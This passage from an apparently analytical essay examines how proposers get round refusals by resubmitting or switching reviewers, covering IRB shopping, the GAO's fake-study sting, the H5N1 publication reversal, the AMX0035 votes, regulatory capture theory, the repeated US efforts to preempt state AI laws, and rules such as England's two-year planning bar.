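Even with the advice attached, an official might still have claimed that it concerned an earlier plan, as officials told the Ombudsman in 2017. The record therefore has to describe what the plan the adviser assessed would do, not identify it by name. For Robodebt, one sentence would have been enough: "The department will divide annual income evenly across fortnights and raise debts without confirming when people earned it." A rule could then require the proposer to mark which part of that sentence was no longer true.

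The record should also include the main figures, because they are harder to disguise than the wording. If a proposer claims to have removed the feature that made a plan cheap or fast, the plan's cost or speed should change too. When reviewers refuse a proposal after weighing its benefits against its risks, they should write down how large they thought each was and what would have changed their minds. With such a record for flibanserin, outsiders could have seen whether the FDA lowered its estimate of the risk in 2015 or gave the same benefit more weight.

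## Changing the reviewer or the second hearing

A proposer can also resubmit a refused plan unchanged to a different reviewer or under a different procedure. The longest record of proposers switching reviewers comes from US medical research, where an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most studies on people before they start. An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main interests are outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. In IRB shopping, a sponsor takes a study to another board after the first one objects, and the second board may not know about the objection.

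### The second board that did not know

Until the 1980s most boards belonged to the hospital or university where the research took place. Then drug companies began running large trials in private doctors' offices, and independent boards were formed to review them. These are mostly for-profit companies that a sponsor hires. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that the independent boards its investigators interviewed took about 11 days to decide on a new study, while the academic medical centers they visited took about 37. A sponsor could therefore have a good reason to prefer an independent board. But a sponsor that disliked one board's findings could also hire another without mentioning the first.

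The companion overview, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *IRBs*, mentioned "a few situations" in which this had happened. It recommended prior-review disclosure, which would require sponsors and investigators to tell a board about any earlier review of the same research plan. Some of the independent boards also wanted such a rule. Nearly all the studies that independent boards reviewed had no federal funding, so sponsors were free to choose the board. This made independent boards the most likely to unknowingly receive a study that another board had rejected.

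The FDA took up the recommendation four years later in *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), a notice asking for public comment. The inspector general was troubled that a second board might not know about the first one's concerns, but FDA officials stressed that the inspector general had never objected to challenging a refusal or seeking a second board's opinion.

A second board can correct a mistaken refusal just as well if it knows about the earlier refusal. If it doesn't know, it will judge a returning study as if it were new, although an unchanged proposal that another board has refused is more likely to be bad than a new one.

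A disclosure rule is hard to write, and most of the FDA's eight questions were about the details. If two investigators are using the same research plan at different hospitals, and one hears that a board has refused the other, does she have to tell her own board? What if her board has already approved the study? A refusal clearly counts as unfavorable, but it is less clear whether a decision to approve a study with conditions, ask for major changes or schedule another review also counts.

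The FDA also asked whether sponsors should disclose approvals. Requiring them to disclose only refusals makes sense only if an unfavorable review is more likely to be right than a favorable one. But if sponsors disclose every decision, a board may copy a famous hospital's decision even if it was poor. The first board's reasons would help the second judge how much weight to give its decision, but boards did not generally have to record their reasons for approving a study. The FDA would struggle to enforce any version of the rule, since it would have no record of the first review either.

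### Fifty-five comments

IRB Advisor's *Under scrutiny* quoted several of the people who replied. Robert Nelson, who chaired the review committees at The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, thought the problem was significant and perhaps widespread. His board had recently rejected two studies over safety and the use of an invasive measurement on young children. One sponsor never answered the board's concerns. The other study was going ahead at other institutions, and Nelson had no assurance that their boards knew of the objections.

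Two executives at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline replied that nobody had shown the existing safeguards to be inadequate. The American Society of Gene Therapy worried that if a board approved a trial after learning that another had refused it, and a patient was then hurt, the patient's lawyers could use the earlier refusal against the board that approved the trial. Stacey Berg, who chaired the boards at Baylor College of Medicine, argued that every board has to review every study completely, so a board gains nothing from learning that another approved the study.

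Berg's argument is reasonable for approvals but weaker for refusals, because even a complete review can miss things. In one of the FDA's examples, a board member happened to know of animal studies showing a greater risk than the consent form stated. A second board without that expert could work just as hard and never learn of those studies. The fear of lawsuits also supports both sides, since a board that would be embarrassed to explain why it overrode an objection probably ought to look at the objection again.

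The FDA gave up the idea in January 2006. According to its *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), most of the 55 commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many feared that exchanging information among boards would add much work and delay reviews without protecting anyone. The HHS office that oversees federally funded research said it had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly in studies HHS conducts or supports. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not occur or was not enough of a problem to justify a rule.

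This was thin evidence for that conclusion. The FDA had asked how often a hidden practice took place and treated the lack of reports as an answer. A board that isn't told a study was rejected elsewhere can't report it, and the sponsors, who do know, have little reason to. Nelson could report a case only because he was on the refusing side and happened to learn that the study had continued elsewhere. The HHS office's assurance covered federally supported research, while the inspector general thought the main danger lay in research without federal money. None of this shows that shopping was common.

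The worry about workload was more justified. If 100 hospitals join a trial and each has its own board, the last board could receive 99 earlier reviews, nearly all of them approvals. A narrower duty to report only refusals and unresolved safety objections would have avoided most of that paperwork.

### A rule that works in one direction

Federal regulations do stop one way around a refusal. Under 45 CFR 46.112, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials of a hospital or university may not approve research that a board has not approved, even to avoid losing a grant, though they may block research that a board has approved. The FDA's version for the products it regulates, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by institution*, has the same effect.

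The rule greatly affects the odds. Suppose there are two reviewers like those in the earlier example, who each pass 10% of bad proposals and 80% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| What the proposer needs | Bad proposals that go ahead | Good proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from one reviewer, with no second chance | 10% | 80% |
| Approval from both reviewers | 1% | 64% |
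| Approval from either reviewer | 19% | 96% |

A one-way rule puts an institution in the second row, and IRB shopping puts a sponsor in the third. In the second row, more than a third of the good proposals fail. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. For experiments on people, the regulators evidently thought false approvals were much worse.

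The rule has a gap, though, because it refers to approval by "an IRB." The institution's officials can't overrule a board's refusal, but nothing in this section prevents the sponsor from finding a different board that will approve the research.

### One fake study, three boards

How much a sponsor gains by switching boards depends on how much the boards differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this by sending the same fictitious study to three real independent boards. Kutz (2009) described the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license and a device for healing women after surgery. The device matched the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices.

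The first board asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe." GAO had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board didn't check this in the FDA's public database. The second board wanted to see the results of the animal tests that the study mentioned. The third asked for surgical diagrams and raised questions about timing and locations. GAO's investigators couldn't answer comments this detailed, so they withdrew from both reviews. Afterwards an employee of the second board called the study "junk." A member of the third board, which had voted unanimously to reject the study, said it was the riskiest thing he had ever seen there.

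According to ProPublica, the board that approved the study was Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast IRB later agreed to take no new FDA-regulated studies and then closed.

GAO also set up a fake board, with a mailbox as its office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company applied to add a clinic to a continuing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five other companies inquired. The advertisements did not offer to approve every application, and the companies may have wanted only a quick answer, but none of them had to show anyone that the board was competent.

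GAO's test shows that boards can disagree completely about the same documents. The formula for repeated review treats a wrong approval as a random error that could happen in any round. But if one board is more lenient than the others, a sponsor who keeps looking will find it, and can go straight there with the next study. Three boards are far too few to estimate how many would approve a dangerous study, and GAO picked these three because they asked for relatively little paperwork at the start. It also approached them in parallel, so it didn't test how a board treats a study that another board had rejected.

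If the first board had known that another board had refused the study and that its members considered the device frighteningly risky, it would presumably have checked the claim about FDA clearance. When GAO called the second board, somebody there asked whether anyone else had approved the study.

### One board for every site

The market has since become more concentrated. According to the GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), independent boards reviewed 25% of the drug research in its FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have reduced the universities' share in 2020 and 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of the total. A sponsor whose study is turned down therefore has fewer companies to try next. A company that has absorbed half a dozen competitors may also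 recognize a study that one of its panels has already turned down, if it keeps their records together. But losing a big sponsor to its only serious rival would hurt, and some of the experts GAO interviewed thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study to satisfy a client.

Nobody knows whether that happens, because nobody measures how well boards protect people. HHS's research-protection office aims for three or four routine inspections a year, though the country has about 2,300 boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year of all kinds, but these check whether boards follow the regulations, not whether their decisions are sound. GAO's suggested methods for measuring effectiveness included mock studies much like the one it had used in 2009. In 2024 the FDA said it would inspect independent boards at least once every five years. It had found that they reviewed about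 half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection.

Increasingly, only one board also reviews a study that runs at many hospitals. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to expect this of the multi-site studies it funds. Since January 2020, federal rules have required it for most HHS-supported research involving several US institutions. The sensible aim is to avoid dozens of duplicate reviews, but having a single board changes how much a sponsor can gain by picking the right one.

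Suppose a bad study would run at five hospitals, and any board has a 10% chance of approving it. With five independent boards, there is a 41% chance that at least one approves and the study starts somewhere, usually at a single hospital. With one board for all five, there is a 10% chance that it starts at all of them. If the sponsor can't try again, the average number of hospitals running the study is 0.5 in either case. But a sponsor that switches boards after a refusal can now gain approval at all five hospitals, rather than at one as under the old system of separate boards. If it can try three boards in turn without disclosing earlier refusals, the chance of approval at all five rises from 10% to 27%.

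The sponsor also has more reason to shop for a board before its first request. If it already knows which board is the most accommodating, it can go there first, leaving no refusal for anyone to disclose. It therefore matters who chooses the board, and the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) explains that for federally supported studies, the funding agency either names it or decides whether to accept the one the lead institution proposes. In the same document, the FDA proposed extending single-board review to the research it regulates, including privately funded trials. DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency* describes that proposal as relying on a board "selected by the sponsor." The proposal had not taken effect by May 2024.

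A hospital with doubts can still conduct its own review, but that review no longer counts towards compliance under the federal rules for multi-site research. Its officials can keep the study out of their own hospital, as 45 CFR 46.112 allows, but they can't stop it at the other four.

Single-board review removes the best argument against prior-review disclosure. The commenters in 2002 pictured a hundred boards sending one another reports about the same trial. If a trial normally has one review, a second one is unusual, and a sponsor could report it in a paragraph.

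### Refusals that anyone can read

A duty to disclose depends on the honesty of the person who was refused. The oversight body can avoid that problem by publishing the refusal. For decades the FDA did not publish its complete response letters, because it treated them as the company's confidential information. Investors, doctors and patients mostly learned of a refusal from whatever the company chose to announce.

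In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (BMJ, 2015), Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA checked how much the companies left out. They divided 61 refusal letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release. They found 93, or 14%. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases contained nothing that matched the letter.

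The companies left out things that any reader would want to know, as well as details that a short press release could fairly omit, such as a remark about the wording of a label. In 32 of the letters the FDA asked for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness, and in 13 of those cases the company didn't mention the request. In seven letters the FDA reported more deaths among people who took the drug, and only one of the seven companies announced that.

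The first batch that the FDA released in July 2025, about 200 letters, covered only products that it had later approved, so readers learned nothing about drugs it had not approved. In September the agency added 89 letters, including some for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release future letters soon after sending them. The FDA still redacts trade secrets, but a company that returns with an unchanged application, or takes the drug to a regulator abroad, now has to assume that everyone involved has read the objections. Research ethics boards have no equivalent, so the next board still depends on the sponsor to tell it about an earlier refusal.

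### The bird-flu papers

When a proposal goes back to the same body, the members already know what they decided, but whoever organizes the second hearing can still influence the result. In the dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one of the reviewers complained about this in writing.

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers that some scientists feared could help someone cause a pandemic. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. That December the board advised unanimously against full publication, recommending that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Like Axon's ethics board, it could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while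 the argument continued.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a small group, made up mostly of flu specialists and including both lead researchers, that favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. The US government then asked its own board to reconsider. The board met behind closed doors on March 29 and 30 and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12–6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarification.

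Since December, both groups had rewritten their papers to explain the results more clearly and say more about the public health benefits and the safety precautions. The board had heard new information about the benefits and risks in closed briefings, and the government had just issued a policy for overseeing research of this kind. The December compromise depended on a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody had managed to set one up. Members who had favored a middle course were therefore closer to having to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

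Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and a member of the board, thought the meeting had been unfair. In an April letter to the NIH, which soon leaked, he wrote that officials had designed the agenda and the list of speakers to produce the outcome. He said the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits from the researchers themselves and from others in their field who had an interest in the result, but had not heard from comparable experts who took the opposite view. He also thought poorly of the classified security briefing. He thought the officials had wanted a way out of a difficult situation, and that the same problem would return with the next paper.

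The NIH ran the board's office and had helped pay for both research projects, but that doesn't prove its staff stacked the meeting. Somebody had to invite the speakers, and the people who had made the revisions could best explain them. The split vote is some evidence against Osterholm, since a third of the members still opposed one paper after hearing the same presentations. If the agenda alone had decided the matter, the two results would probably have been more alike. But his complaint could still be right if the agenda swayed only a few members, because a switch of three votes would have turned 12–6 into a tie.

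### AMX0035

The second hearing for the drug AMX0035 was public, so it is easier to see what was different. Amylyx, a small Massachusetts company, developed the drug for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles and usually kills within a few years. The company had run one trial, in which 137 patients took either the drug or a placebo. Those on the drug declined somewhat more slowly over 24 weeks, and a longer follow-up suggested that they also lived several months longer. The FDA at first wanted a second trial before it would consider the drug, but it relented in 2021 after patients' groups protested.

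On March 30, 2022, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether the trial and its follow-up established that the drug was effective. The committee voted 6–4 that they did not. The vote wasn't binding, and the FDA extended its review by three months and called the committee back.

Amylyx submitted more analyses before the advisers met again on September 7. Some were meant to correct the survival figures for placebo patients who had switched to the drug after the trial. Others compared the patients with people from older studies or used biological measurements from an Alzheimer's trial. No new ALS trial had reported results. The FDA's reviewers wrote before the meeting that they did not find the additional material persuasive.

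The question had also changed since March. The FDA now asked whether the available evidence was sufficient to support approval, and told the advisers they could consider how serious ALS is, how few treatments there were and that a larger trial was under way. A person can consistently believe that a drug has not been shown to work and that dying patients should be allowed to have it.

The third change was the company's promise to withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed. Justin Klee, one of its two chief executives, made the promise at the meeting in response to a question from Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office. The FDA was considering an ordinary approval, which lacks the special withdrawal powers of an accelerated one, so a voluntary withdrawal would be much quicker than a forced one. Some of the advisers mentioned the promise when they explained their votes.

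This time the vote was 7–2 in favor. Only four people had voted yes in March, so at least three of the seven had not. The FDA approved the drug on September 29, and Amylyx set a list price of about $158,000 a year.

Results from the larger trial, with 664 patients, came out in March 2024 and showed that the drug had done no better than the placebo after 48 weeks. In April, Amylyx announced that it would take the drug off the market, as Klee had promised. Sales in 2023 alone had been about $381 million.

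The second vote could still have been right even though the trial failed. The drug appeared fairly safe, and a patient with two years to live could not wait for the trial. If it had succeeded, the decision would have given thousands of people an effective treatment 18 months early. But the advisers who doubted the evidence in March were right, and the new analyses that came between the two votes turned out to be a poor guide to the drug's effect. If the September vote was justified, it was because of the balance of risks for dying patients, together with the promise, not because the case for the drug had become much stronger.

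### Speakers, wording and the burden of proof

A promise can change a vote even when the evidence stays the same. The reviewer in Henry and Ottaviani's model has to be 80% sure that a product is good, because a bad approval does four times as much harm as a good one does good. If a promise to withdraw the product halved that harm, the threshold would fall to 67%. An adviser who thinks there is a 70% chance that the drug works should vote no before the promise and yes after it.

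That is a legitimate reason to change a vote, provided the promise is reliable. Amylyx kept its word at great cost, but it could have argued instead that the second trial was flawed, or that patients who felt better deserved to stay on the drug. The biosecurity board could not have used the same reasoning, because nobody can withdraw a published paper from the people who have read it.

The wording of a question can also lower the threshold, but less visibly. If the FDA had asked the committee the March question again in September before asking the new one, the two September votes would have separated the advisers who had come to believe the drug worked from those who still doubted it but thought patients should have it. Instead, news reports compared the 6–4 vote against with the 7–2 vote in favor as if both votes had been on the same question.

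The burden of proof moved in both cases. The March question required Amylyx to have established that its drug worked, while the September question let an adviser accept doubt because of the need. In December 2011 the biosecurity board stressed how grave the harm could be if the details got out. It later explained its reversal by saying that the revised papers did not appear to provide information that would immediately enable someone to endanger public health or national security. This change turned uncertainty about misuse from a reason to hold a paper back into a reason to publish it, because the people who wanted to restrict the paper had not made their case.

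The choice of speakers is harder for outsiders to assess, since a list of names doesn't show what the missing people would have said, but they can at least ask who argued for the original decision. At both FDA meetings on AMX0035, the company and patients spoke, and the agency's reviewers also presented their doubts. Osterholm complained that nobody was assigned to defend the original decision in March 2012. The members who had written the December advice attended as judges, and they had to weigh a prepared case for publication against objections they had to recall or work out themselves.

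FDA advisers also vote and give their reasons in public, so outsiders know that some of them relied on Klee's promise. The biosecurity board deliberated in private, so no one outside it can tell how many members changed their minds because of the revised manuscripts and how many because of the briefings.

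## Unequal staying power and regulatory capture

Osterholm complained that nobody argued the other side at the biosecurity board's second meeting. Objectors may also be absent because they lack the resources for another round, even if nobody excluded them.

### The price of another round

Suppose a company wants to build a waste plant that would earn it $10 million and cost 10,000 neighbors $1,200 each, or $12 million in all. Each hearing costs the company $100,000 for lawyers and consultants, and costs the neighbors' group $20,000 for an expert. The company should keep applying as long as it thinks its chance of winning is better than 1%. The neighbors have more at stake in total, and a hearing costs them only $2 each. But somebody has to collect the $2, and neighbors who don't pay get the same protection as those who do, which lasts only until the company applies again.

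The company needs to succeed only once, so it matters whether the objectors turn up to every round. If they turn up to each round with probability q, and the rounds are independent, they are present at all n rounds with probability q^n. At 90% per round, that is 59% for five rounds and 35% for ten. At 80%, it is 33% and 11%.

The objectors' absence makes approval more likely, but not certain. Suppose the committee approves the plant 5% of the time when the objectors attend and 30% of the time when they don't. Over five rounds, the company has a 23% chance of approval if the objectors always attend and a 32% chance if they attend 90% of the time. If their chance of attending falls from 100% in the first round to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in the next four, the company's chance of approval is 56%.

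Objectors are much less likely to miss a round when there are several groups of them. If three groups each attend 80% of the time, independently, there is a 92% chance that all ten rounds will have at least one group present, compared with 11% for a single group. The real chance may be lower, because the groups may rely on the same donors, or each may stay home because it expects the others to go. Attendance can also rise over time, since objectors who have been through one round already have a mailing list and an expert report.

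Each round also makes work for the reviewers. They have to explain a refusal and perhaps defend it on appeal. Like the patent examiners described earlier, they may then see the applicant again.

### Concentrated interests and repeat players

The economist Mancur Olson explained the neighbors' difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A large group tends not to organize when each member has only a little at stake, because each can leave the work to the others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry can offer politicians votes and money in return for favorable rules, while most voters don't find it worth their time to learn what those rules cost them. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

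That claim was too strong, since Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 even though most of the companies affected wanted to keep the rules that protected them from competition. Environmental and consumer groups also manage to organize, often with money from foundations or from members who care about more than their own share of the harm. Olson's argument is more useful for predicting which groups will struggle to keep participating than which will win.

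The legal scholar Marc Galanter described another advantage in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished repeat players, such as insurers, from "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car crash. An insurer with thousands of claims can settle the ones it would probably lose and fight the one with the most favorable facts. Its opponents accept the settlements because they want compensation and don't expect to be in court again. The resulting precedents then favor the insurer. Galanter called this "playing for rules". A company with ten refused proposals could do the same by contesting only the weakest refusal and citing the resulting approval in the other nine cases.

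Companies with more money can also submit more material. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner wrote that US agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and risk losing in court if they overlook an important one. Companies therefore have good reason to submit everything they can, and nobody has much reason to stop them. If an expert reads 30 pages an hour and charges $200 an hour, checking a 3,000-page file costs the neighbors $20,000, and they have to spend the same again if the next application adds another 3,000 pages. Wagner called the result information capture. It can happen without bribery, secrecy or bad intentions, because something as complicated as a chemical plant can require a long file.

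In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak argued that regulators may adopt an industry's views because they see its people as members of their own group, admire their status or know them personally. Repeated requests give these relationships time to develop. But a regulator who spends years talking to bank executives may also learn something true about banking, which looks much the same as capture from outside.

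### What would show capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an oversight body is steered away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it oversees. People often infer it from a decision they dislike. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the model of drug approval described earlier, and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under their standard, someone alleging capture should first define the public interest in a way that others can dispute. They should then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused it through its actions.

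A reversal after a refusal meets none of these requirements by itself. In the study by Sacks and colleagues, most of the drugs that companies resubmitted to the FDA eventually won approval, so one would expect a reversal even from an uncaptured agency. Suppose a captured body approves 90% of resubmissions and an uncaptured one approves 80%. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance of capture should raise that to 22% after seeing one reversal.

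Better evidence would be a record showing that the reviewers still believed their original objection when they approved the proposal. It would also help to know whether they kept refusing similar proposals from applicants with less money, and what the industry did between the refusal and the approval. Each of these needs checking against more ordinary explanations, such as new data or a change in the law.

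The industry's intent and action are easy to establish in the flibanserin case, because Sprout paid for a campaign to get the drug approved. It is much harder to show that the FDA shifted away from the public interest, since the new safety data could also explain the approval. The evidence therefore doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture, but it doesn't rule capture out either.

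### Lobbying and agency decisions

Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters measured the imbalance in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Industry also submitted 81% of the formal comments. No public interest group commented for many of these rules, so in the attrition model these were rounds without objectors.

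*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes between the draft and final versions. Agencies tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and did so more when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Other commenters had no such effect. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, 2015) found a similar pattern in more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the president's budget office. Rules were more likely to change when groups lobbied the office, including when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

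These are associations, and they may arise because businesses lobby hardest on the rules they expect to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee tried to correct for this statistically. The businesses' comments may also be right, in which case the agency should follow them.

Expertise seems to matter more than numbers. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Steven Balla and colleagues looked at more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the EPA and found the agency less responsive to them than to detailed technical comments. This puts objectors whose main resource is their number at a disadvantage.

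Frank Baumgartner and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about money in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that the side with more resources did not reliably win, partly because wealthy groups often opposed each other. Policy was hard to change when the status quo had active defenders, and about six in ten issues ended with no change.

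None of these studies follows one refused request through several rounds to see whether persistence alone changed the answer. They support parts of the attrition model, especially the unequal attendance, but they don't show how much each new request raises the chance of approval.

### The attempts to bar state AI laws

Since 2025, some US politicians have repeatedly tried to preempt state regulation of AI, meaning that federal law would override state law. Legislatures, unlike safety reviewers, are meant to reconsider questions they have already decided, because their members change, events change members' minds, and no Congress can bind the next one. The Senate's 99–1 vote against one version of preemption did not settle the question, and supporters did nothing improper by raising it again. The dispute is still a good test of whether repeated proposals wear opponents down, because opponents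 had to respond to each new attempt.

| Date | Route | What states would lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | The power to regulate AI, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Annual defense bill | The power to enforce their AI laws | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Some federal funding, and any laws that courts strike down | Agencies carried out part of it |
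| June 2026 | Draft House bill | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Sponsors rewrote it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Sponsors began revising it |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Laws less protective than the federal one | No full text by November 29 |

Supporters have serious reasons for wanting one national rule. The December order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that 50 sets of rules are hardest on startups and that some states are in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. President Trump warned that China would catch up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.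 About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. From the industry's side, then, the states keep making new proposals. A company that opposes such laws has to fight in many capitals every year, and losing in one large state can change how it operates everywhere. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. Preemption would replace all these contests with one that the industry would need to win only once. States could then recover their powers only if Congress changed the law or a court struck it down. The June 2026 draft would have softened this by expiring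 after three years, so supporters would have had to seek preemption again.

Contrary to the simple model, the opponents did not tire. More than 260 state legislators objected to the first attempt (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). More than 290 signed a letter against the second (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*), and 36 state attorneys general sent their own (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). In June 2026, more than 200 legislators from 42 states objected to the House draft (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). Different people organized these letters, so the totals only roughly measure how many opponents stayed involved. But unlike the neighbors of a waste plant, state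 legislators oppose preemption as part of their job, and their own power is at stake. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also contested each federal move after the December order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Supporters changed the proposal and also tried to attach it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to that bill, and anyone who wants to block one may have to hold up the whole bill. In the agenda-setter model, this makes the consequences of refusal worse. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that there was no argument that the ban had anything to do with defense, and called it "more galling" that its supporters were trying again despite so much opposition.

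The executive order then took the question to agencies and courts. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also asked for a proposed federal law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that only the Justice Department had done its part by the order's March 11 deadline. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, supports federal oversight of AI but thinks only Congress can override state laws broadly, since lawsuits deal with one law at a time.

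Even so, Colorado replaced its AI Act, which was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, five weeks after a company sued over it. Elon Musk's xAI filed the suit on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement within days. On May 14, before any court had ruled on the suits themselves, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

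Of these episodes, Colorado comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company openly sued to get rid of a law, and the state weakened it. But the legislature had already postponed the law in 2025, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the state's retreat from it. The federal government argued that the old law could force AI models to give false answers. If that was right, replacing it may have served the public.

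In Congress, repetition mostly produced concessions. When Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft in June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, narrowed the ban on state laws. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but backed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal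 (so far)”*, also from Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted changes, and objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

Trahan's outline of November 19 went further and largely met the objection about maximum standards, because it would keep state laws that were more protective than the federal one. It did not specify who would decide whether a law was more protective. In July, Trahan's office had quoted nine organizations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them. A federal minimum might leave the industry with much the same patchwork of state laws it has now.

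Several politicians with different aims made these proposals, so treating them as one industry campaign would be misleading. In September 2026 no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By late November Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws, and the question was due to go to a House with a Democratic majority in January.

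## Existing rules that limit asking again

Nothing prevented supporters of preemption from bringing it back to Congress within months of a 99–1 defeat. Some other bodies limit how soon or how often a proposer can return. Many of these limits include a changed-circumstances test, under which the body hears a refused proposal again only if something material has changed.

| Rule | What triggers the bar | How long it lasts | Who judges similarity | What lifts it early |
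|---|---|---|---|---|
| English planning, section 70A | A lost appeal, a minister's refusal, or two council refusals without an appeal | Two years | The council | A significant change in planning policy or other relevant facts |
| Scottish planning | Much the same | Five years | The council | Much the same |
| English planning, section 70C | An enforcement notice against any part of the development | No fixed end | The council | The council's choice to hear the application |
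| House of Commons | A decision on the same question | The rest of the session | The Speaker | A substantially different motion |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A user's refusal of consent | One repeat request allowed within a year | The company, then the European Commission | A different purpose |
| NIH research grants, 2009–2014 | Failure of the one permitted resubmission | No fixed end | NIH staff | A substantially new project |

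### The two-year bar in English planning

Richmond's council declined to consider Henry Harrison's application under section 70A of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990*. A council can use this power for two years after an inspector dismisses an appeal over a similar application, or after a minister refuses one that the government has taken over. The council can also use it if it has refused more than one similar application in the past two years and the applicant has not appealed. An applicant who does not appeal the council's first refusal therefore gets at least one more try.

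Under the Welsh version of section 70A, repeated refusals by the council do not trigger the bar. An applicant who never appeals can therefore keep applying, while one who appeals and loses can face the bar for two years. This discourages appeals, which is odd because an appeal is the best way to find out whether the council was right.

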